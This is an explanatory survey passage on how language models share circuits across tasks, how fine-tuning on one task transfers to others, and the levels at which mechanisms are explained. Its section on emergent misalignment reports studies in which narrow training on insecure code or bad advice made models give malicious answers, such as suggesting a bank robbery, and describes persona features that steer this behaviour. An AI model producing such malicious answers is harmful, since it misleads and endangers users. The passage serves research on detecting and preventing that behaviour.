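Low specificity is a defect only if tasks should have separate circuits. Li and Subramani point out that models may instead have learned general operations, such as looking up a fact or connecting a name with its role, and use them wherever they apply. These operations would be worth studying and might explain how a model handles combinations it has never seen.

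Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of them MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads directs 76% of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, where many models send attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Another head, in layer 15, directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It concentrates on the digits in addition problems and on the names in indirect object identification. This head might have the general job of fetching whatever the task requires. But attention weights show only where a head reads from, and Li and Subramani didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks.

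Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested whether the same heads behave differently when only the task changes. Their prompts describe a graph with three points by stating whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One instruction asks whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and another asks, about the same graph, whether there is a direct arrow from A to C.

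In each of five models, researchers picked three heads at increasing depths. They pushed an earlier head's output up and down by a fixed amount and measured the response in the later ones. In Falcon-H1 1.5B, the earliest head's effect on the deepest more than doubled when the question was about the direct arrow instead of the path. Its effect on the middle head went from clearly negative to slightly positive. A circuit diagram would show the same three heads for both tasks, but not that their effects on each other had changed.

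In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task without changing the instruction. They computed a task vector, the average activations for "read fact 2" minus those for "read fact 1". At an early layer, they added this vector when the prompt asked about fact 1 and subtracted it when the prompt asked about fact 2. The models switched to the other task's answer on all 512 prompts where the two tasks had different answers, and stayed correct on all 512 where the answers agreed. Random changes of a similar kind changed no answers. When the prompt asked about fact 1, adding the vector made the later heads respond mainly to fact 2 instead of fact 1. For Gemma's deepest selected head, the share of its response that came from fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points.

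This is good evidence that a shared head can carry different information in different tasks, but weaker evidence that the head itself works differently. If earlier layers pass on only the relevant fact, a later head could process its input the same way each time and still respond to a different fact. To examine this, Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how one head's output affects a later head's output, separately for each of the two task states. Using the estimate for the right state instead of their average reduced the prediction error by 54% in Gemma but only 5% in Qwen. In Qwen, at least, most of what changed may have been the information reaching the heads.

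These heads also contribute little to the answer on their own. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored one of them to its original output after switching the task, they recovered less than 2% of the change in the model's preference. Still, two tasks can have the same heads in their circuits without treating the input in the same way. Kumon and Yanaka's results for *anything* raised the opposite possibility, that different heads write the same signal. Overlap could therefore overstate or understate how similarly the model handles two tasks.

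### Arithmetic and language

Kisako and colleagues found much clearer divisions between tasks. They compared ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and designed several to separate what a prompt looks like from what it requires. The model calculates "2 * 1 + 3" in one task and "two times one plus three" in another. In a third, it rewrites the symbols as words without calculating, and in a fourth it converts words back to symbols. The linguistic tasks include subject-verb agreement, choosing *he* or *she* to match a name, and naming the category that roses belong to.

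The two calculation tasks had relatively similar circuits despite sharing no symbols, and so did the two conversion tasks. Calculation and conversion had much less similar circuits, even when they started from identical expressions. When Kisako and colleagues ran tasks on each other's circuits, the agreement, pronoun and category tasks formed another group, and there was little transfer between arithmetic and linguistic tasks. People hope for this sort of map, in which tasks are close together when they require the same ability rather than the same vocabulary.

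Kisako and colleagues also tested whether language and arithmetic share a mechanism for structure. Reading "6 + 2 * 5" requires grouping 2 with 5, much as reading a sentence requires grouping words into phrases. They asked models which part of such an expression to calculate first, and asked a similar question about short sentences. Neither task's circuit could do the other task. More surprisingly, the circuits for finding the order of operations and for calculating couldn't fully do each other's tasks either, which may mean that the models don't calculate step by step as a person would.

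The groups were fairly stable across models and still appeared when Kisako and colleagues kept 5% of edges instead of 2.5%. One exception was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the 2.5% circuit for writing out an expression could also calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a fixed 2.5% cut-off includes edges that such an easy task doesn't need. When they kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 in Qwen3 8B, the conversion circuits transferred less to other tasks.

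They also scored only the first token of each answer in the main experiments. When the task is to write "2 * 1 + 3" in words, that token is *two*, so the model needs to convert only one digit. The difference between calculating and writing out might be smaller if the whole answer were scored. Some models were poor at some tasks. The smallest Qwen answered only 30% of the category questions correctly, and a circuit is hard to interpret when the model mostly fails the task.

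### Judging in different formats

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), instead reports extensive sharing. Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, and the grade can depend on how they ask for it. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

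Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits for five kinds of judgement: whether a sentence is acceptable, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, which reply is better, and how positive a review is. In Gemma 3 12B, any two circuits shared about half or more of their components. For each dataset, they also compared the circuit for giving a rating from 1 to 5 with the circuit for choosing a label such as yes or no. They call the part common to both formats the *latent evaluator* and treat the rest as components that produce the answer in each format.

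The overlap isn't strong evidence for a common evaluator, because unrelated tasks overlapped by about as much on average in Li and Subramani's experiments. This comparison is rough, since the models and circuit sizes differ. All five judging tasks also use the same 1-to-5 rating format, which might account for some of the shared components.

Removing the evaluator is a better test. When Feldhus and colleagues gradually deleted its edges, judgement collapsed. They also compared how removing its components and removing random sets of the same size affected accuracy on factual questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on medical questions fell from 78% to 48% when they removed the evaluator and to 20% when they removed random sets. The pattern was reversed in Gemma 3 12B, where accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the evaluator and to 56% without random sets. They conclude that judgement is a separate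 module in some models and entangled with factual knowledge in others. In the four models they call modular, removing the evaluator harmed accuracy less than removing random components on every factual test but one.

This provides a useful control that simple overlap lacks, though a fall from 78% to 48% is still substantial. The factual questions also test only one kind of task other than judging. Removing the evaluator might damage addition or translation as much as judgement, in which case the evaluator would be more general than its name suggests.

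Feldhus and colleagues then copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that deserved the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a "no". In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer switched to the positive label at least 99% of the time on three datasets with plenty of pairs. In most other cases it rarely switched. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the other four models switched less than 5% of the time. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's judgement was sound but the format-specific components failed to use it. They support this with further experiments in which a single direction at the evaluator's heads did influence the output. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator's activations depend on the format. If so, the shared components would not carry the same judgement in both formats, much as Mohapatra and Bassett's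 heads carried different facts.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Li and Subramani | Kisako and colleagues | Feldhus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Edges | Edges and the components they join |
| Circuit size | Top 10% for each example | Mainly top 2.5% for each task | Mainly top 200 edges |
| Tasks | Six, mostly unrelated | Ten, in designed groups | Five kinds of judgement |
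| Main causal test | Remove another task's circuit | Keep only another task's circuit | Remove the shared part |
| Result | Blocks shared by all tasks, neurons by few | Separate circuits for arithmetic and language | A shared core, separate from factual recall in some models |

The studies disagree partly because they compare circuits at different levels of detail. Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks but connect them differently, so edges will usually overlap less than components. In Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 27B, Feldhus and colleagues found that different judging tasks used largely the same components but shared fewer of the edges between them. Kisako and colleagues' low overlap is therefore compatible with Li and Subramani's high overlap.

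Both studies used EAP-IG, so the extraction method can't be the main reason they differ. The method does affect how far tasks seem to share components, as the comparison with RelP shows. The broad division that Feldhus and colleagues describe depends less on the method. When they traced the circuits again in two models using rules similar to RelP's, the evaluator they recovered matched the original far more closely than expected by chance.

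Whether a test removes a circuit or keeps only that circuit matters at least as much as granularity, because the two tests can support different conclusions about the same model. Suppose addition needs some general components and some arithmetical ones, while subject-verb agreement needs the same general components and some grammatical ones. Removing the agreement circuit takes away the general components, so addition fails and the circuits don't look specific. Addition also fails if only the agreement circuit is kept, because the arithmetical components are missing, and this makes the circuits look separate.

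Li and Subramani's results for addition fit this account well, because the components found only in addition's circuit mattered much more to addition than to any other task. The results for the other five tasks don't fit it, because removing their exclusive components did them no particular harm. For those tasks, EAP-IG may have picked up noise, or the task-specific part of the computation may lie in individual neurons or edges.

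*Weight Patching*, a study of instruction following by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), suggests another way general components could end up in many circuits. They point out that a component can look important in activation patching because it collects and passes on a signal, even if the ability comes from parameters elsewhere. To look for the source, they copy the weights of one head or neuron from a fine-tuned model into the original and measure how far this restores an internal direction associated with following instructions. They describe early components that carry the ability, heads in the middle layers that gather and route the signal, and later components that turn it into a response. If different tasks have their own sources but share routing heads, their circuits would overlap in the middle layers, and activation patching alone could make this overlap look like a common algorithm.

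The choice of tasks and the way researchers corrupt the prompts also matter. In three of Li and Subramani's six tasks, the corrupted prompt keeps the same question but reorders the options. The circuit therefore has to account for which letter the model picks, and comparing the two prompts could cancel out much of the processing of the science in a science question. At the level of neurons, only the circuits for the two halves of ARC have something in common, although one would expect all three to. Those two tasks come from the same benchmark and have the same kind of prompt, so neuron circuits may be specific to a style of prompt rather than to a task.

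Kisako and colleagues' paired tasks, which present the same calculation in symbols and in words, would be a good way to test this. If the neurons that matter for "2 * 1 + 3" also mattered for "two times one plus three", but not for writing the expression out, they would be specific to calculation. Nobody has yet run these tasks through both the removal and the exchange test at each level of detail, so it is still hard to separate the effects of the level of detail, the test and the task.

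## Predicting how training on one task changes behaviour on others

Before fine-tuning a model on one task, a developer would like to know how the training will change its behaviour on others. Predicting these changes is a tougher test of a map of tasks than comparing it with another map, because a prediction can be plainly wrong. Weber and colleagues' gradients predicted such changes in an easy case, where the tasks were related grammatical ones and training lasted at most 20 steps. Practical fine-tuning often runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, and its side effects can appear on tasks very different from the training data.

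### Adding and subtracting tasks

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues proposed treating the result of fine-tuning as a vector. If θ₀ stands for all of a model's weights (its parameters) and θ_A for the weights after fine-tuning on task A, the weight-space task vector is

Δ_A = θ_A − θ₀

Adding Δ_A to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model back. Subtracting it should make the model worse at the task, which is useful if the task is something like writing insults. Adding several of these vectors at once is a simple form of model merging:

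θ_merged = θ₀ + α_A Δ_A + α_B Δ_B

The numbers α_A and α_B set the weight given to each task. Merging needs no training data, so it appeals to people who have several fine-tuned models but not the datasets they were trained on.

If task A raises a weight by 0.5 and task B lowers it by 0.5, adding the changes leaves that weight where it started, and the merged model may lose some of both abilities. Some later methods try to reduce this interference. TIES, for example, drops the smallest changes and resolves sign conflicts before adding. A successful merge is harder to interpret than a failed one, because the two tasks might depend on different weights or require the same change to the same weights.

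Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, tested merging on translation between English and four Indian languages. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for each language and direction, on roughly 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

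| | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Trained on Hindi | 37.8 | 17.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Trained on Bengali | 25.1 | 33.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Trained on Tamil | 18.2 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 3.0 |
| Trained on Telugu | 19.0 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 31.8 |
| Best merge of all four | 33.5 | 27.0 | 10.0 | 18.1 |

Language family did not consistently predict whether training on one language would improve performance on another. In two pairs of related languages, training on either Hindi or Bengali improved performance on the other, while training on either Tamil or Telugu worsened it.

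The best merge kept 68% of the specialists' average score. In the opposite direction, from English into the four languages, merging failed almost completely. The specialists averaged 18.2 and the original model 2.3, while the four merging methods averaged between 0.3 and 3.6. Gain and colleagues contrast this with the 70% to 90% that merging commonly keeps in multi-task studies.

One set of weights can evidently handle all four languages, since a single copy trained on them together averaged 11.2. The contrast between joint training and merging is clearer for German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the original model already translated better, with an average of 19.4. On these languages, the jointly trained copy matched the specialists at 24.8, while the best merge reached only 20.9. The conflict is between the changes that separate training runs made, so a failed merge is weak evidence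 that two tasks are far apart.

Gain and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models by recording how often each MLP neuron was active in each specialist. In the middle and upper layers, the cosine similarity of these rates between specialists was typically above 0.98. Because the rates can't be negative, even unrelated ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone using a map based on shared neurons would therefore have predicted an easy merge in both directions.

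CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same inputs, gave a different result. At the last layer, the average CKA between specialists on the translated text was 0.78 to 0.89 when they all translated into English, but only 0.10 to 0.25 when they translated into different languages. To test whether the late layers were responsible, Gain and colleagues replaced the last five layers of the merged model with those of the specialist for the target language. The merged model's average score rose from 3.6 to 7.2, compared with 4.2 when they replaced five other layers chosen at random. This shows that the late layers are part of the problem, though 7.2 is still far below 18.2. The CKA scores came from the finished specialists, so nobody could have used them to predict the problem before training.

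### The layers that change and the layers that matter

Researchers often study fine-tuning by looking for the parts of the model that changed most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these parts are also the ones that matter for the task. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For every layer, they measured how much the attention patterns had changed and how similar the activations were before and after training. They then used edge attribution patching, a gradient method like those for finding circuits, to pick the 400 most important connections in each fine-tuned model.

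The activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance. The 400 connections seem to matter, since corrupting them cut performance by 79% to 86%, while corrupting 400 random ones cut it by 44% to 67%.

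There are at least two reasons to expect this mismatch. First, the residual stream is a running sum, so the last layers can show a large change even if training altered only an early one. Second, the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. For example, if the gradient of an answer's score is (3, 0), attribution patching estimates that changing the activation by (0, 5) leaves the score the same, while changing it by (0.2, 0), which is 25 times smaller, raises the score by 0.6.

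Li and colleagues then asked whether shared connections predict transfer. Fine-tuning on one kind of task usually worsened performance on the other kinds, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their 400 connections (the correlation was 0.5 in GPT-2). However, the amount of overlap did not predict whether training would help or harm another task. In the smallest Qwen2 model, two sets of reviews, SST-2 and Yelp, shared 35% of their connections, and training on SST-2 improved performance on Yelp by 17%. SST-2 shared 40% with one of the translation datasets, and training on SST-2 reduced performance on that dataset by 99%.

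How much performance fell also depended heavily on which task the model was trained on first. In Llama 3.2 1B, training on sentiment reduced performance on other kinds of task by between 53% and 99%. Training on question answering or translation reduced it by between 2% and 29%, although the overlaps were much the same. Sentiment classification teaches a model to answer with a single label, so perhaps the model began to do this on other tasks too, which would have little to do with shared components.

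The study's freezing experiment is a more direct test. Li and colleagues identified the components that two tasks shared, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. They compared performance on the second task with what it was after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Translation | +46% | +84% |
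| Translation | Question answering | +4% | +44% |

Freezing also helped in all five combinations that involved sentiment. This suggests that changes to the shared components cause some of the damage. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, so the experiment needed a control that froze an equal number of components the tasks don't share. The 46% gain is also odd, because ordinary training on question answering had reduced Llama's translation performance by at most 13%. A 46% gain would leave the model translating better than before any fine-tuning, which protecting old components can't explain by itself.

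### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result that ordinary categories of task gave no reason to expect. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The models were tested on 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

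For each subject, Wang and colleagues also trained models on correct answers to the same kind of request. These models did not become misaligned, so the topic and format of the training data can't be the cause. The loss of safety training can't be the whole cause either, because the effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had any. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had produced.

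Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report comparable rates in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* for four open models with roughly 8 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another language model graded the answers, and 17% to 35% were coherent but misaligned. After training on correct answers from the same field, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

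Other studies have found the effect less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training early mostly avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training text. Since Vetter and colleagues found it in all four of their much smaller models, the choice of dataset probably matters at least as much as model size.

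Correct answers are not always a safe control either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had written for an online forum. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

### A shared direction and misaligned personas

If training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice have similar side effects, they may change the model in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2025. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), they found that models fine-tuned separately on different harmful data had similar directions in their activations associated with misalignment, and that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

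Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same attention heads produce these directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. In each copy, they found the misaligned direction by subtracting the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. They moved each head's output from the fine-tuned copy into the original model, and ranked the heads by how far this shifted the activations towards that direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

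Three random lists of five from the 368 candidates would almost never have even one head in common. But all three copies started from the same weights, and the researchers found each direction using the same pairs of answers, so some agreement was likely. The intervention is better evidence. They replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote answers, and counted how many answers were misaligned:

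| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy, unchanged | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the replacement didn't simply break the model. These rates come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of those heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers, so the heads have roughly the same function in each copy.

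Wang and colleagues describe in more detail what the shared change represents. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 that increased most, they selected the ten with the strongest effects on misalignment. The strongest feature, which they call the *toxic persona*, is most active on text by morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

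Their explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character, because acting like that character makes such outputs more probable, and the character's other habits are strengthened too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that characters are learned in pretraining. In an open model called OLMo 3, directions for personality traits formed early in pretraining, and these early directions could still steer the finished model. To explain why training doesn't produce a model that is bad only at code, Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Soligo's group, which found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one.

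Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their open models. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature raised a well-behaved model's misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never had this effect. However, the size of the change was a poor guide here too, since how much a feature's activity grew during fine-tuning did not correlate with how strongly it could steer the model. Some of the best features for causing misalignment failed to reverse it, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always work through the features that are easiest to steer with.

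### Forecasts made before training

Most of these measurements come from a model that is already misaligned, but Wang and colleagues found an early sign. When they mixed correct and incorrect data, the toxic persona became more active with only 5% incorrect data, while misalignment tests still showed 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The increased activity could warn a developer that a dataset contains something harmful, but only after training on it. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, found that internal measures tracked during training, such as the size and direction of the updates, did not reliably change when behaviour did.

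Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get harmful answers afterwards. They recorded the model's activation on each test question, measured its size along 150 random directions, and fitted a regression from these measurements to the fine-tuned model's scores. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. But fitting it requires fine-tuning the model and grading its answers to other questions first. The method could save some testing, but a developer couldn't use it to decide whether to start the training.

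Another of their measures uses only the model before fine-tuning, comparing its activations for test questions with those for the training prompts. In the Qwen models they studied, the more similar these activations were, the more fine-tuning moved them in the same directions. This relationship explained 84% of the variation in the middle of the network and 26% at the last layer, compared with under 5% for random directions. However, the measure predicts changes in activations, and two questions can undergo similar changes without getting equally harmful answers.

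Gradients predicted behaviour better in a related problem, the loss of safety when a model trains on harmless data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safe behaviour. After training on them, one model complied with 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after training on 100 random examples. The gradients therefore predicted part of the damage but didn't identify any set of examples that was safe to train on.

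*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a check before training can mislead. The first updates may be perpendicular to the directions in weight space that matter for safety, so they look harmless. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and the path can curve into those directions later. Under the theory's conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would do 16 times the damage.

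Examining the training data might be more promising. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found in 2026 that data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if the features it activates lie close to toxic ones. A developer could check this before training and remove the worst examples. This would only work for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to look for, because the developer has to know which features count as toxic.

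Vetter and colleagues tested a similar idea. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably make the models misaligned, so similarity in these features is not enough to predict what training does. Fine-tuning did change the models' behaviour when a language model had rewritten the same material as questions and answers. The effect therefore also depended on the form of the text or on its having come from a language model.

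## What a task-level explanation says about mechanism

One account of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning on bad advice teaches the model to write as a malicious character would. This explains why the misbehaviour spreads to unrelated questions without referring to any part of the model. Haseeb and Tahir identify particular attention heads in their account of the same behaviour, but a list of heads doesn't explain why bad medical advice would change the answers to other questions. The two accounts are compatible because the first is about what the model learned to do and the second is about which heads are involved.

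In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr set out a standard way of relating task-level explanations to mechanism, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which cover what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what it is made of. One of his examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, which shows that the problem the machine solves is addition, but not how it adds or what it is made of.

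| Level | Question | Cash register | Model decoding a cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Adding prices | Predicting the text that follows a coded message |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Perhaps adding digit by digit and carrying | Perhaps shifting each letter, perhaps recalling familiar decodings |
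| Implementation | What carries out those steps? | Gears or transistors | Attention heads, MLP blocks and their weights |

A task-level explanation belongs to Marr's computational level, while a mechanism-level explanation covers the algorithmic and implementation levels. A task space mixes the two kinds of explanation, because its rows are labelled with problems but its entries mostly come from gradients, activations and components. Ku and colleagues place methods of that kind at the implementation level. A high similarity between two tasks therefore doesn't directly show that the model uses one algorithm for both, since the algorithm is on the level between the row labels and the measurements. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers have argued since Marr about how independent the levels are, and the value of a task map for explaining mechanisms depends a good deal on the answer.

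### Errors that follow from the training task

A task-level account can explain quite a lot by itself. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted which problems would be harder for language models without looking inside any of them. They based their predictions on three facts: the models are trained to predict the next word from the words so far (autoregression), they are trained on internet text, and they are neural networks.

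They call this approach teleological, from the Greek word for a goal. An earlier version of the work, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), compares it with a method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, while scrub jays rely much less on stored seeds. One can correctly predict from this, without knowing anything about bird brains, that nutcrackers have better spatial memory than scrub jays.

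For language models, the main prediction is that a probable answer is easier to produce than an improbable one, even when the task has a single right answer and probability should be irrelevant. Bayes' rule shows why this might happen. Given a coded message, the probability of a decoding is proportional to

(how well the decoding fits the code) × (how common the decoding is as text)

A system that applies the code perfectly gives every wrong decoding a fit of zero, so the second factor makes no difference. Suppose instead that the system applies the code slightly imperfectly, giving the right decoding a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.01. If both are equally common as text, the right one has a probability of 0.9/0.91, or 99%. If the wrong one is a thousand times more common, the right one's probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 10), or 8%.

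The other two predictions were that common tasks would be easier than rare ones of the same complexity, and that the probability of the input would matter too, though less than that of the output. McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks and found all three effects. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varies | Accuracy when it is probable or common | Accuracy when it is improbable or rare |
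|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, but with a shift of 12 it produced a fluent, unrelated sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse. People would ordinarily describe these as the same task with a different shift, so an analyst would probably put both in one dataset.

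The comparisons are within a single model and use the same style of prompt, so they are good evidence for the direction of each effect. The theory doesn't predict the size of the effects, so it doesn't explain why reversal falls to 53% and decoding to 13%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them.

These accuracy figures are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It did much better than the older models, especially on rare versions of tasks. It scored 100% on forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% on forming them from the second. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the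 least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues also made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. With less probable sentences, a shift of 13 was again easier than a shift of 12. They also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning, and found that it used far more for the rare version of the acronym task, even though it got almost everything right in both versions.

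*Strategy-Induct* (2026), a study of automatically written instructions, found a similar pattern in several models from 2024 and early 2025. Its instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. Part of the difficulty with rare shifts therefore comes from the prompt. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the effects may be far smaller in the newer models. Token counts would test this better than accuracy, which is probably near its ceiling.

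The models can't be relying only on a procedure that shifts each letter separately, without regard to the resulting word, because that would be equally accurate on probable and improbable sentences. But the results don't identify the procedure that the models do use. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability might affect o1 in two ways: the model might drift towards common text as it writes out its reasoning, or it might favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. Both would produce the same errors, and users could see the length of o1's reasoning but not its content.

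### One sum, two procedures

The problem is easier to see in modular addition, because researchers can train a small network on it and examine every weight. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with 59 numbers instead of 12, and found two procedures that both reach perfect accuracy.

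Both begin by placing each number on a circle, as on a clock face. The *Clock* procedure, which Nanda and colleagues had already described, then adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. A network has coordinates and not angles, so it has to use formulas such as

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

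and this requires multiplying the two inputs together. Attention can do the multiplication.

The *Pizza* procedure instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, halfway between the 12 and the 1. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which is again the 1. An ordinary MLP block can approximately double the angle using absolute values, so *Pizza* doesn't need attention to multiply.

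The two procedures give each possible answer c a different score. With one circle, and w as the angle between neighbouring numbers,

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 1 + 3 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for 1 + 7, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 + 8, so a network can't distinguish the two sums using a single Pizza circle. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is not nearly opposite on another.

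Zhong and colleagues compared a normal transformer with one whose attention they fixed to be uniform. When they kept only one circle in the uniform-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers being added. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. In the normal transformer, accuracy on a single circle did not depend on the difference between the numbers, which is what the Clock procedure predicts. As the researchers mixed in more uniform attention, networks switched from the Clock procedure to the Pizza procedure, even though every network in the comparison got all the test sums right. The transitions were fairly sharp.

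Correct answers alone therefore don't show which procedure a network uses, though its confidence may, because the Pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. More detailed records of behaviour narrow down the possible mechanisms more than accuracy does. But the two procedures cover a minority of cases. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones placed the numbers on circles. The rest had learned something else, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

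Two later papers dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Each group of neurons in these networks similarly narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In one Pizza network, a group narrows it to about every fourth number (59/15 = 3.93). Combining several groups with different intervals leaves only one candidate, and the Clock network does much the same.

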